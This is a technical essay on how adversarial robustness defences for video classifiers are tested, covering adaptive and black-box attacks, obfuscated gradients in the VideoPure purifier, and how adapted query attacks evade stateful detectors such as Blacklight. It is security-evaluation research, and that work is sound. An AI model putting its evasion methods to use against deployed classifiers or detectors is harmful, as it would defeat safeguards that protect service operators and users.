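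Tang and colleagues also define the score unusually, as the share of misclassified adversarial clips that the defence restores to the correct label. If PGD fools the classifier on 95 of 100 clips and the defence restores 70 of those 95, the restoration rate is 73.7%. If the defence also labels the other five clips correctly, robust accuracy is 75%. The difference is small when the attack fools the classifier on nearly every clip.

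The definition is harder to apply to DiffHammer. An attack on the complete system does not need to fool the classifier on its own, so it is unclear which clips belong in the total, and DiffHammer's scores are best read as approximate. With 500 clips per dataset, sampling error is fairly small, but gaps of two or three points between rival methods still mean little.

The 19% score for defence patterns is suspiciously high. If the patterns add a fixed amount d to each clip, the defended system is f(x + d), and an attacker who knows d faces an undefended classifier with a shifted input. Undefended classifiers kept less than 10% accuracy against PGD in the tests by Hwang and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, so a well-tuned attack should probably push the score below 19%. This is an inference from the design, and it would not hold if the patterns made the classifier's errors rarer.

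FMVP's 31% may also be too high. To save memory, the team computed DiffHammer's gradients through a shortened purifier with four steps, but tested the finished clips on the full one with ten, so the attacker was working with an approximation of the real defence. The team also credits the general version with "significantly complicating gradient estimation" for attackers. That difficulty could explain its higher score even if there are no fewer adversarial examples.

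These doubts mostly suggest that true robust accuracy is even lower. They do not make the PGD results reliable, since a successful adaptive attack shows that adversarial examples exist, regardless of how it found them. The exact ranking under DiffHammer is less certain, and a stronger attack could change it again.

### When black-box attacks were enough

The PGD attacks in these comparisons are defence-unaware but not strictly black-box. Their results are direct evidence of what happens when an attacker ignores a defence, but weaker evidence about query attacks on the complete system.

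Some truly black-box attacks did get past the defences. Tang and colleagues tested their FeatureFool attack against their own reproductions of two defences, temporal shuffling and defence patterns, using 100 adversarial videos per test. They had not adapted the attack to either defence, but between 62% and 68% of its videos still fooled C3D or I3D.

They attribute the result against shuffling to FeatureFool's use of the same pattern in every frame. This supports the inference from Hwang and colleagues' static perturbations but doesn't directly confirm it, because FeatureFool typically changes a pixel value by more than twice the 4/255 limit in those experiments.

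Two older attacks, Sparse-RS and Adv-watermark, succeeded on only about 40% of videos after the defences, partly because they were also less successful on undefended models. An attack that overlays transparent text comments is a fairer comparison with FeatureFool because the two had similar success rates before shuffling was applied. On C3D and UCF-101, shuffling reduced the comment attack's success rate from 72% to 51%, but FeatureFool's only from 70% to 66%. Testing with the comment attack alone would therefore have suggested that shuffling had a moderate benefit, even though it had almost none against FeatureFool.

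FeatureFool and FMVP share several authors, including Duoxun Tang and Xi Xiao, so their results are not fully independent checks on the same defences. A separate team, Jiang and colleagues, ran a transfer test. They created attacks on the non-local network with a version of temporal translation and tested them on SlowFast, then did the reverse, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Average accuracy was 32.3% without a defence, 33.3% with shuffling and 48.7% with DiffPure's DDPM version.

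In this case, the black-box test exposed a weakness that an attack with more access had missed. Shuffling looked about 84% robust against PGD with full access to the classifier, but it gave almost no benefit against a transfer attack with no access to the target. The transfer attack was stronger partly because it had a larger budget, but that does not explain why shuffling added only one point to the undefended score.

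## How can a reader tell that a defence was attacked too weakly?

Readers can often spot a weak attack from contradictory results in a paper's own tables. For example, an attacker with full access to a model can do everything an outsider can, so if the outsider does more damage, the attack with full access must have missed adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues listed several such signs in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues included them in their 2019 guide to testing defences. These signs cast doubt on the highest scores of VideoPure, which faced more kinds of adaptive attack than most video defences.

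### The warning signs and the reasons for them

An attacker who knows the defence can ignore that knowledge and submit the same clip as one who doesn't. The best adaptive attack should therefore never leave accuracy higher than an attack designed without knowledge of the defence does.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine image defences that run an iterative procedure on each input, as VideoPure does. All nine were less robust than first reported. For one defence, the designers' adaptive attack had done no more damage than their attacks on the classifier alone. When Croce and colleagues attacked the complete system on a set of small images, accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the 49.3% that the classifier achieved without the defence.

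A black-box attack that beats a white-box one also suggests that the white-box attack was too weak. This usually happens because the gradient is useless, which severely weakens attacks that follow it but not attacks that work without it. The problem may not show in overall success rates, so Carlini and colleagues also compare results input by input. A gradient-free attack should succeed on very few inputs where a gradient attack fails.

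True robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. A much larger budget should lower accuracy noticeably, but SecVid's scores against untargeted GEO-TRAP stayed flat.

If nothing limits how much an attacker may change a clip, the attacker can replace it with a different one, so every attack should succeed. Carlini and colleagues also point out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by half its range can turn any picture solid grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which is right about 1% of the time on UCF-101.

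Random search, which tries random perturbations within the budget, is a much cruder method than PGD. If it finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, PGD is not working properly. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points. This is slow for video purifiers. VideoPure takes 8.5 seconds per clip on its designers' hardware, so 100,000 attempts on one clip would take about ten days.

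Extra steps change nothing once an attack has found everything it can, and Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to confirm this. But if even the early steps achieve nothing, or a single step does more damage than many, the search is probably stuck. Plotting the loss helps to distinguish the two cases, because in a working attack the loss rises before levelling off.

An attack with too few steps can also make a defence look strong. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-tested an image defence that had 48% accuracy against ten steps of PGD. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0%. They also found that PGD in four widely used software libraries returned the last input it tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model, so a successful attack could be counted as a failure.

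### How VideoPure works

VideoPure uses a video diffusion model to purify a clip, then asks the classifier to label several purified versions. It works in five stages:

1. An encoder compresses each frame into a grid one eighth as high and one eighth as wide, with four values at each position.
2. The system moves the compressed clip towards noise in a few small steps. It adds the noise that the diffusion model predicts for the first frame, copied to every other frame.
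3. The diffusion model removes the noise again, and each step produces an estimate of the clean clip.
4. An optimisation step adjusts each estimate.
5. A decoder turns seven adjusted estimates back into video. The classifier labels all seven, and the most common label wins.

Ordinary inversion predicts noise separately for each frame, and the diffusion model then restores the clip so accurately that it also restores the perturbation. The second stage, temporal inversion, instead copies the first frame's noise prediction to the other frames. This makes the inversion and denoising paths differ slightly, which removes fine detail but keeps the main structure. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, this change alone raised accuracy against defence-unaware PGD from 36.6% to 94.1%.

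The optimisation in stage four has two competing aims. If z₀ is the compressed input and z is the current estimate, it takes a step to reduce

L = λ₁ · (mismatch between neighbouring frames) − λ₂ · ‖z − z₀‖.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms of L. The first term keeps the frames consistent with the estimated motion. The second has a minus sign, so reducing L pushes the estimate away from the input, which is intended to remove the perturbation.

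None of these stages is random, so VideoPure should give the same clip the same label every time.

### Scores in the wrong order

Jiang and colleagues attacked the complete system as well as the classifier alone. The table gives VideoPure's accuracy at 4/255, in per cent. "TT" stands for temporal translation.

| Classifier and dataset | No attack | PGD, defence-unaware | PGD with BPDA | PGD with Diffattack | TT, defence-unaware | TT with BPDA |
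|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, UCF-101 | 96 | 94.1 | 100 | 89.1 | 55.4 | 80.2 |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 98 | 75.2 | 90.1 | 63.4 | 68.3 | 85.1 |
| Non-local, Kinetics-400 | 91 | 90 | 98 | 81 | 61 | 73 |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 93 | 82 | 91 | 71 | 66 | 82 |

In all four rows, PGD and temporal translation both did less damage with BPDA than when they ignored the defence. Against DiffPure's DDPM version, the adaptive form of these attacks did more damage in all eight comparisons.

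On the non-local network with UCF-101, adaptive PGD caused fewer errors than no attack. VideoPure mislabelled four of the 101 unaltered clips but labelled every attacked clip correctly.

Raising the perturbation budget widened the gap between VideoPure's accuracy against defence-unaware PGD and its accuracy against adaptive PGD. At 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, its accuracy was 94.1%, 85.1% and 73.3% against defence-unaware PGD, but 100% against adaptive PGD at all three budgets. DiffPure's accuracy against adaptive PGD kept falling as the budget rose, to 32.7% at 16/255. At that budget, defence-unaware PGD fooled VideoPure on 27 clips. An attacker who knew about the defence could have submitted those same 27 adversarial clips, but adaptive PGD found no adversarial examples.

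Jiang and colleagues also found that VideoPure's accuracy against adaptive PGD did not change with the number of steps. They plotted the loss over 20 steps for 20 videos. It rose sharply for the weak defences and more slowly for DiffPure, but for VideoPure it only fluctuated within a narrow range.

Temporal translation, at the same budget as adaptive PGD, fooled VideoPure on 45 of the 101 UCF-101 clips. For those clips, there were perturbations that raised the loss enough to change the label, but adaptive PGD did not find them. The flat loss under adaptive PGD is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

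BPDA's use of the identity function probably weakened the attack. Diffattack, which uses the purifier's own gradient, was more effective than defence-unaware PGD in every row of the table.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, explain why the identity is a poor approximation of diffusion purifiers. Simple filters and JPEG change their input only slightly, but diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images. In one test at 4/255, the team computed each attack on a small diffusion purifier and then tried it on the image version of DiffPure. BPDA with EOT succeeded on 15.8% of images, while two attacks that used the small purifier's own gradient succeeded on 60.0% and 63.6%.

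The identity probably suits VideoPure even less, since its optimisation is designed to push the clip away from the input. The estimated gradient may sometimes point the wrong way, so that PGD makes the correct label more likely. That would explain how the attack corrected four of VideoPure's mistakes. A tester could easily check this by reversing the direction of every PGD step.

### Why trapping an attack is obfuscation

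Jiang and colleagues designed the voting stage to "trap the attack optimization in a local optimum". A local optimum is a point that no small step improves on, although better points may exist elsewhere.

Suppose the classifier labels all seven versions of a clip correctly, but the attacker's gradient mainly reflects one of them. PGD may change that one vote and then stall, leaving a six-to-one majority for the correct label. Jiang and colleagues give a similar reason for the optimisation stage, which they say adds complicated noise at every step of the attack and so makes the gradient hard to estimate.

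Both explanations describe obstacles to a search. Neither gives a reason why fewer adversarial examples should exist within the budget, so they match the definition of obfuscated gradients. Jiang and colleagues also tested the parts separately, on the non-local network with UCF-101:

| Parts in use | No attack | Defence-unaware PGD | Adaptive PGD (BPDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal inversion | 97.0% | 94.1% | 39.6% |
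| Inversion and voting | 97.0% | 95.1% | 69.3% |
| Inversion and optimisation | 89.1% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| All three | 96.0% | 94.1% | 100% |

Adding the optimisation to inversion lowered accuracy on clean clips and on clips from the uninformed attacker. It raised accuracy, by 59 points, only against the attack that had to estimate a gradient through it. If the optimisation removed many adversarial examples, it should also have helped somewhat against perturbations made without it.

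The figures for inversion are more encouraging. Replacing ordinary inversion with the temporal version raised accuracy from 36.6% to 94.1% against one attack and from 13.9% to 39.6% against adaptive PGD. Temporal inversion may well make the classifier more robust, but the best evidence of its strength against adaptive PGD is the 39.6% accuracy, far below the headline 100%.

The temporal translation attack fooled VideoPure on 45 clips using only the classifier's gradient, so it avoided the trap. Jiang and colleagues therefore could not reply that the defence is secure in practice because no attacker can find a way through it.

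Croce and colleagues found a similar problem in an image defence that makes the classifier more confident in its initial prediction. This flattens the loss and hinders any attack that relies on confidence scores. The designers reported 79.2% accuracy, but under an attack that used only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6%, the same as without the defence.

Croce and colleagues also attacked a defence that purified pictures in several iterations. Its designers had reported 51.0% accuracy. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate pictures, so that the attack pushed all of them towards a wrong label, and accuracy fell to 3.7%. An attacker could likewise add up the loss over the seven versions in VideoPure's voting stage and try to change every vote at once.

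### AutoAttack and the black-box test

AutoAttack found adversarial examples for VideoPure, which labelled 22 of the 30 test videos correctly (73.3%), compared with eight for DiffPure. VideoPure's accuracy was higher against PGD with BPDA, at least 90% with either classifier.

The 73.3% is still an upper bound. Jiang and colleagues combined AutoAttack with BPDA, so its gradients had the same weakness as adaptive PGD's. Croce and colleagues note that AutoAttack was not designed for defences that run an optimisation on each input. In the experiments in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), PGD was more effective than AutoAttack against diffusion purifiers when both attacks used a surrogate for the purification process.

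In the transfer test between the two classifiers, average accuracy across both datasets and both directions of transfer was 50.8% with VideoPure and 32.3% without a defence. The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the 4/255 used in most of the other tests, so the 50.8% is not comparable with the scores at 4/255.

The large budget also makes the result harder to interpret. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that untargeted transfer attacks at 16/255 may succeed by degrading the image generally rather than by exploiting a weakness the two models share. In their image tests, the best transfer method fooled ordinary classifiers 71.9% of the time at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255. VideoPure's gain of 18.5 points may therefore come partly from cleaning up visible damage.

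The black-box result is another warning sign that adaptive PGD was too weak a test. VideoPure failed on about half of the clips from an attacker with no access to the target. Adaptive PGD, at the same budget and with full access to VideoPure and the non-local network, fooled it on none of the UCF-101 clips. The comparison is loose because the black-box figure of 50.8% averages four tests and the attack methods differ, but the gap is very large.

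### The average and the worst case

Jiang and colleagues summarise VideoPure's performance on UCF-101 with the non-local network as an average of 85.9% over six attacks. An attacker needs only one attack to work on a given video, so the average is a poor guide to the worst case.

| Attack | Clips labelled correctly | Clips broken |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, defence-unaware | 95 | 6 |
| PGD with BPDA | 101 | 0 |
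| Temporal translation, defence-unaware | 56 | 45 |
| Temporal translation with BPDA | 81 | 20 |
| EOT with BPDA | 98 | 3 |
| PGD with Diffattack | 90 | 11 |

Suppose that the attacker can choose the best of the six attacks for each video. The number of clips broken depends on how much the six sets of failures overlap:

- If temporal translation broke every clip that any other attack broke, the total is 45. VideoPure then gets 56 of 101 right, or 55.4%.
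- If no two attacks broke the same clip, the total is 6 + 0 + 45 + 20 + 3 + 11 = 85. VideoPure then gets only 16 right, or 15.8%.

The failures add up to 84.2 percentage points, which leaves 15.8%. If each video is attacked with whichever of the six attacks works best on it, accuracy is therefore between 15.8% and 55.4%. It is probably above 15.8%, because similar attacks tend to break the same videos. Anyone with the results for each video could calculate it exactly.

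The average also depends on which attacks the testers include. VideoPure makes no random choices for EOT to average over, so EOT with BPDA should be almost the same attack as PGD with BPDA. Including both counts one weak attack twice. Without these two, the average falls to 79.7%.

Rankings are uncertain for the same reason. DiffPure's DDPM version averaged 66.7% against the same six attacks, and its lowest score was 39.6%. Its failure rates across the six attacks add up to more than 100%, so its accuracy against the best attack for each video could be anywhere from 0% to 39.6%. This range overlaps with VideoPure's, so a reader cannot tell from the published averages which defence would do better.

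### Sampling error

Each score also depends on which videos the testers happened to choose. For a score p measured on n videos, the usual 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

A score of 55.4% on 101 videos has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, so the score on similar videos could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%. VideoPure's score of 22 out of 30 under AutoAttack has a margin of about ±16 points, or a range of 57% to 89%. DiffPure's score of eight out of 30 in the same test has a range of roughly 11% to 43%. These two ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain VideoPure's lead.

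The margin of error accounts only for which videos were chosen, not for the possibility that a better attack would succeed on more of them. A test on a million videos could therefore give a very precise robustness figure that is far too high.

Sampling error does not explain the reversed scores either, because both attacks used the same videos and VideoPure is deterministic. The gap between 94.1% and 100% is only six clips, but each of them has a known adversarial example at 4/255 that the adaptive attack failed to find.

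### What the signs leave open

A warning sign is a reason to doubt an attack, but it does not prove that a better one exists. On VideoPure, other attacks succeeded where adaptive PGD failed for at least 45 of the 101 clips. For the clips that no attack broke, the warning signs show only that adaptive PGD's failure is poor evidence of robustness. Some of those clips may have no adversarial examples at 4/255.

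Pintor and colleagues attacked six well-regarded image defences with no limit on the perturbation, and for every defence the attack failed on at least two of ten pictures. An attack with no limit can always succeed, so these failures show that the attacks were flawed. Pintor and colleagues call the evaluations unreliable, but they did not show that the accuracy measured for the defences at the normal perturbation limit was wrong.

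In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed a more direct check on the attack. They keep most of the defended model but replace its last layer with one that chooses between two labels. They train this layer so that at least one point within the budget gets a different label from the original picture. This ensures that an adversarial example exists, so a good attack should find it.

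The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two. They stress that a defence may still be effective if its evaluation fails the test, but that the evaluation gives no grounds for confidence in it.

The absence of warning signs does not prove robustness either. DiffPure's scores against PGD with BPDA were in the expected order and fell as the budget grew, yet EOT still exposed a large weakness in the DDPM version. Later tests also lowered the image version's score on a set of small pictures, from the 71.29% its designers reported to 51.13% in a 2023 re-test and 45.83% under the attack in *ADBM* (2024).

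A stronger attack on VideoPure could settle much of the doubt. Tang and colleagues left VideoPure out of their 2026 comparison, so they did not test it against DiffHammer there. An attacker could also avoid VideoPure's optimisation and voting stages by computing a perturbation on a simpler diffusion purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did this for images, with perturbations limited to 4/255, and fooled eight other purifiers between 58% and 96% of the time.

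## When is a black-box test the right test?

Many companies keep their classifiers' parameters private. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, give commercial image-recognition services and number-plate readers as examples. An outsider can submit an input and see a label, perhaps with a score, but cannot run PGD on the system. If a video service only needs to stop outsiders, a test that gives the attacker full access to the model measures resistance to an attacker the service may never face.

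### The case for testing from outside

Query attacks cost money. At $2.40 per thousand predictions, the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted for one image service, V-BAD's targeted attacks would cost about $80 to $200 per clip. Operators can also limit the number of queries. If each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 50,000 queries takes one account 50 days.

Attackers face further obstacles in real systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second checks whether an account got its access legitimately, and the third looks for unusual activity. Only the fourth runs the deep-learning models that researchers usually attack.

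The first layer alone blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time. When the filter blocks a post, the attacker typically can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next day. In laboratory query attacks, the attacker gets a clear answer every time, so even a black-box test may give the attacker more information than a real outsider would have.

Defences also cost money, and Apruzzese and colleagues argue that it is reasonable for companies to prepare for the most likely threats first. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* similarly concludes that many attacks are either too unlikely to justify the cost of a robust model or better handled outside the model, though it also identifies cases where a robust model is necessary. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026)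 applies this reasoning to network intrusion detection software, which outsiders are not meant to query.

Independent testers can often run only black-box tests. Of the 88 security papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only 20% included experiments on real systems, partly because companies rarely let researchers see how their products work. A customer may learn more from a black-box test of the actual product than from a white-box test of a laboratory imitation.

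### What real attackers do

The evidence that attackers avoid gradients comes mainly from phishing, where criminals copy a company's web page to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise these copies. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers checked about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

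The tricks on those 100 pages were simple. Attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Nothing suggested that anyone had computed a gradient. The researchers also searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

The team examined only pages that the detector was unsure about, so this evidence would miss any adversarial example that made the detector confidently wrong. The team also concedes that it is extremely hard to tell from a finished page how the attacker made it. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

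Even if the finding is right, it supports only part of the case for black-box tests. The phishers had no access to the model's parameters, but they adapted to the defence by blurring logos and disguising company names, which they expected software to look for. Their behaviour is a reason to limit the attacker's access in a test, but not to assume that the attacker ignores the defence.

The finding also counts against many black-box tests. V-BAD estimates gradients and makes small pixel changes, so it is hardly closer than PGD to blurring a logo. A tester who rejects PGD as unrealistic should hesitate to rely on V-BAD and also try simple edits that exceed the usual perturbation budget. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (2026) reports that eleven input-cleaning defences gave video language models little protection against attacks that do not rely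 on small perturbations.

Attackers without gradients can still be effective. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors that returned only a probability. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped only one of them.

The query counts also didn't measure much of the effort involved. The winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on day 42, while one person had finished on day 12 with 608. Expertise and working time mattered at least as much as queries, and a test that runs standard attack software doesn't include either.

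Testers can model such attackers directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), for instance, considers one who follows the same strategy as a gradient attack but picks candidate changes at random.

### Secret keys and secret methods

The main objection to relying on an attacker's ignorance comes from cryptography. Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key, a small piece of information that its owner can change, stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning and say that designers cannot reasonably expect to keep a defence's algorithm secret, even when they assume a black-box attacker.

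A defence may have a secret key if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random choices made afresh for each input meet both conditions, so the frame order in temporal shuffling is a legitimate secret. A fixed set of numbers added to the classifier's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

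Some secrets fall in between. Buffer Zones, an image defence, uses several classifiers, each of which applies its own fixed, secret transformation to the picture. Replacing a leaked transformation would be slow and expensive because the classifier would have to be retrained to work with the new one, so calling the transformation a key makes it sound safer than it is.

Apruzzese and colleagues know this objection but still think defences against less knowledgeable attackers deserve study, because such attackers are common. One of their reviewers argued that it is reasonable to claim a defence withstands attackers who can only send queries, but not to rely on attackers not knowing what the defender is doing. The team called this point legitimate, so the two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests.

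Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who don't know that a defence exists. Apruzzese and colleagues, by contrast, praise the designers of one traffic-analysis system for testing against such attackers, because attacks of this kind are more likely in practice. But those designers then gave the attacker more knowledge and tested again, which few of the video papers that tested against unaware attackers did.

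Parameters can be hard to keep secret too. Developers often adapt a public model, so an attacker can download the original, which closely resembles the target. Even a rather different model may work as a substitute. When Huang and colleagues attacked VideoChat through the public model BLIP-2, they succeeded almost as often as with full access. Hiding the parameters prevents white-box attacks on that exact model, but an attacker may still be able to run gradient attacks on a substitute with a copy of the defence in front of it.

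### Nine image defences against adaptive black-box attackers

Black-box tests can be demanding. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) gave nine recent image defences a harder black-box test than most of the defences' designers had used. They included random transformations, a form of JPEG compression, groups of classifiers that vote, and ComDefend, which Jia and colleagues had used to repair video frames.

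The study used two kinds of attacker, neither with access to the target's parameters. The "pure" attacker trained a substitute classifier on the original training pictures and their correct labels. The adaptive attacker instead submitted those pictures to the defended system and trained a substitute on its outputs, so the substitute learned to imitate the classifier and the defence together. Both attackers then ran six standard gradient attacks on their substitutes and tested the resulting adversarial pictures on the target.

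Mahmood and colleagues measured how much each defence added:

improvement = accuracy with the defence − accuracy without it,

with both figures measured under the same kind of attack. They used two collections of small pictures with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points against an adaptive attacker with all the training data.

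The exceptions differed between datasets. Buffer Zones did well on both, with a gain of 66.7 points against one attack on CIFAR-10. But it cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures by about 17 points, which would affect every honest user.

The other exception on CIFAR-10 was The Odds Are Odd, which adds noise to copies of a picture and checks whether the classifier's outputs change suspiciously. It gained 19.3 points on average across attackers with different amounts of training data, but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST. The second exception on Fashion-MNIST was a defence that applies a series of random transformations, but on CIFAR-10 its strongest setting usually left the classifier worse off than it was with no defence.

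Buffer Zones and The Odds Are Odd can both reject a picture as suspicious instead of labelling it. This helped by giving the adaptive attacker less information, since the attacker could not use rejected pictures to train the substitute model.

The compression defence Feature Distillation shows why an earlier black-box test may be weak evidence that a defence works. Its designers tested it against an attacker who used a substitute model but could not query the defended system. In the 2020 study, it did roughly as well as no defence or worse against nearly every adaptive attacker. Its best result was a gain of 13.8 points on CIFAR-10.

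Mahmood and colleagues say they did not aim to call any defence broken. They also left out attacks that rely only on queries because, they say, even a little randomness can stop such attacks. The study is six years old and used images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels, so its figures don't carry over to video. Still, seven defences added little protection even though the attackers never saw the target's parameters. A video paper that reports only black-box results could have tested its defence against this kind of attacker.

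### Noise and altered scores

Some defences are designed only to stop query attacks. Some of these add noise to the input, and others alter the scores without changing the label. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) compared both approaches on images.

Score attacks usually track the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. An earlier defence called AAA reports a false margin. With its default setting, it reports a true margin of 4 as 2 and a true margin of 3 as 3. If a change to the input lowers the true margin from 4 to 3, the reported margin rises from 2 to 3, so an ordinary attack discards the change.

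An attacker who suspects this can try the opposite direction. AAA's designers had already replaced their first version with one meant to withstand that response. Fu and colleagues designed the Dashed Line Defense (DLD) to confuse the attacker whichever direction they try. It divides the range of margins into narrow bands, and in half of them the reported margin moves the wrong way.

They tested the defences on 1,000 pictures with a budget of nearly 13/255 and 2,500 queries per picture. The table gives accuracy for one of their three classifiers. The last column shows the lowest accuracy across the ordinary attack and three variations on it.

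| Defence | Ordinary query attack | Lowest of four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Input noise, stronger setting | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AAA, first version | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, revised version | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| DLD | 76.4% | 66.3% |

AAA's first version looked like the best defence under the ordinary attack but was the worst once the attacker adapted. Neither attack used gradients or the model's parameters, so adaptive attacks matter in black-box tests too.

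The score for input noise hardly changed, but none of the variations was designed for noise. There is even more reason to be cautious about DLD's 66.3%. The attack that produced it sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end, and it left even the undefended classifier at 61.5%, whereas the ordinary attack reduced that classifier to 3.1%. DLD's score may therefore be high mostly because this attack is weak.

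Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on how often an ordinary attack can succeed against a randomised version of DLD, even with unlimited queries. If each step changes the true margin by less than δ, the bands repeat over a length τ, and a reported margin moves in the right direction with probability p, the chance of success is at most

p^⌊(τ − δ)/δ⌋,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 6, δ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, that is 0.5 to the power of 11, or about 1 in 2,000. But the proof assumes that the attacker always keeps whichever picture has the lower reported margin. It doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

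DLD never changes the predicted label, so every adversarial example that fools the undefended classifier also fools the defended one. Its true robust accuracy on these pictures is therefore at most 3.1%, the same as without the defence. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that label-only attacks lie outside the defence's scope and that DLD "neither helps nor harms" against them. Their claim is about how hard it is to find an adversarial example from the scores, and readers can judge it on those terms.

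### Detectors that look for similar queries

A remote service can also store users' queries and use them to defend against attacks, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. A query attack submits many slightly different versions of one input, so the service can look for unusually similar queries and then ban the account or refuse to answer.

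A later detector, Blacklight, compares each query with those from all accounts, so opening new accounts does not help the attacker. Its designers reported that every attack they tried failed, including query blinding from the 2019 paper, an adaptive attack that disguises each query by rotating, shifting or zooming it.

Feng and colleagues then adapted six query attacks to four such detectors, using what an attacker can learn from a refusal or a ban about how similar two queries are allowed to be. Against Blacklight, with ImageNet pictures and up to 100,000 queries, all six ordinary attacks had failed completely, but the adapted versions succeeded on 38% to 100% of pictures. For every detector that refuses queries, and on every dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

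The fourth detector bans accounts. Ordinary attacks spread over fewer than 25 accounts beat it at least 98% of the time, and the quickest needed only two.

The adapted attacks used no knowledge of which detector was running, or whether there was one. Keeping the method secret would not have helped, because the detector's refusals revealed what the attacker needed. The defence raised the cost of an attack, but Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost an attacker only $1 to $18.

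A stricter detector also refuses honest users more often. When the team raised Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, while the share of ordinary pictures wrongly flagged rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Over a million ordinary queries, that means 9,000 wrongful refusals instead of 2,000. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

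The trade-off is probably worse for video. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that similarity detectors may flag harmless series of pictures, such as stills from a security camera. Clips from a fixed camera look alike for hours, and users may upload the same popular video thousands of times. A detector for a video service would have to tolerate these similar uploads, which would make attacks harder to detect.

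Researchers have kept proposing new detectors and new ways to evade them. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare queries one pair at a time, because harmless queries can look alike and adaptive attackers can stay just below the detection threshold, and proposes a new detector. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) introduces an attack that uses only the model's output labels and varies its queries at random. Blacklight never detected this attack, although it detected rival attacks 95% to 100% of the time.

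*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) concludes that testers can reliably measure the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy only with a properly adaptive attacker. None of the detectors would flag a successful transfer attack, because a clip submitted only once has no earlier queries to resemble.

### When a limited claim is sound

Designers can legitimately claim protection against black-box attackers alone, as long as they state that limit. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to respect it too. If designers claim only to stop query attacks, someone who fools the defence using the model's gradients has learned something useful about it but has not refuted the claim. Designers should also state what the system returns, since attacks that see every score need far fewer queries than those that see only a label. SecVid does not qualify as a black-box-only claim, because its designers assumed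 a much stronger attacker than they tested.

The attacker in the test must know everything about the defence, including its settings, except a replaceable key. If the claim covers black-box attackers in general, some of the tests should use substitute models with a copy of the defence attached. If the claim is explicitly limited to query attacks, the tests can leave out these substitute models.

The test's queries must go through the complete defended system. Feng and colleagues kept each detector running throughout their attacks, so it could refuse queries or ban accounts as it would in practice. VCR-Bench's non-adaptive mode leaves the defence out of the attacker's queries, so it does not support this kind of claim.

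The query budget should match the number of queries a determined attacker could make. The 2,500 queries in the DLD experiments would be far too few for a targeted attack on video, since V-BAD needed at least 34,000 on average against models with no defence. With such a small budget, nearly any video model would look safe. Attackers can also get around a per-account limit by using several accounts. At 1,000 queries a day per account, 50,000 queries would take 50 days with one account but only two with 25. If a perturbation works on more than one clip, the attacker also needs fewer queries per clip.

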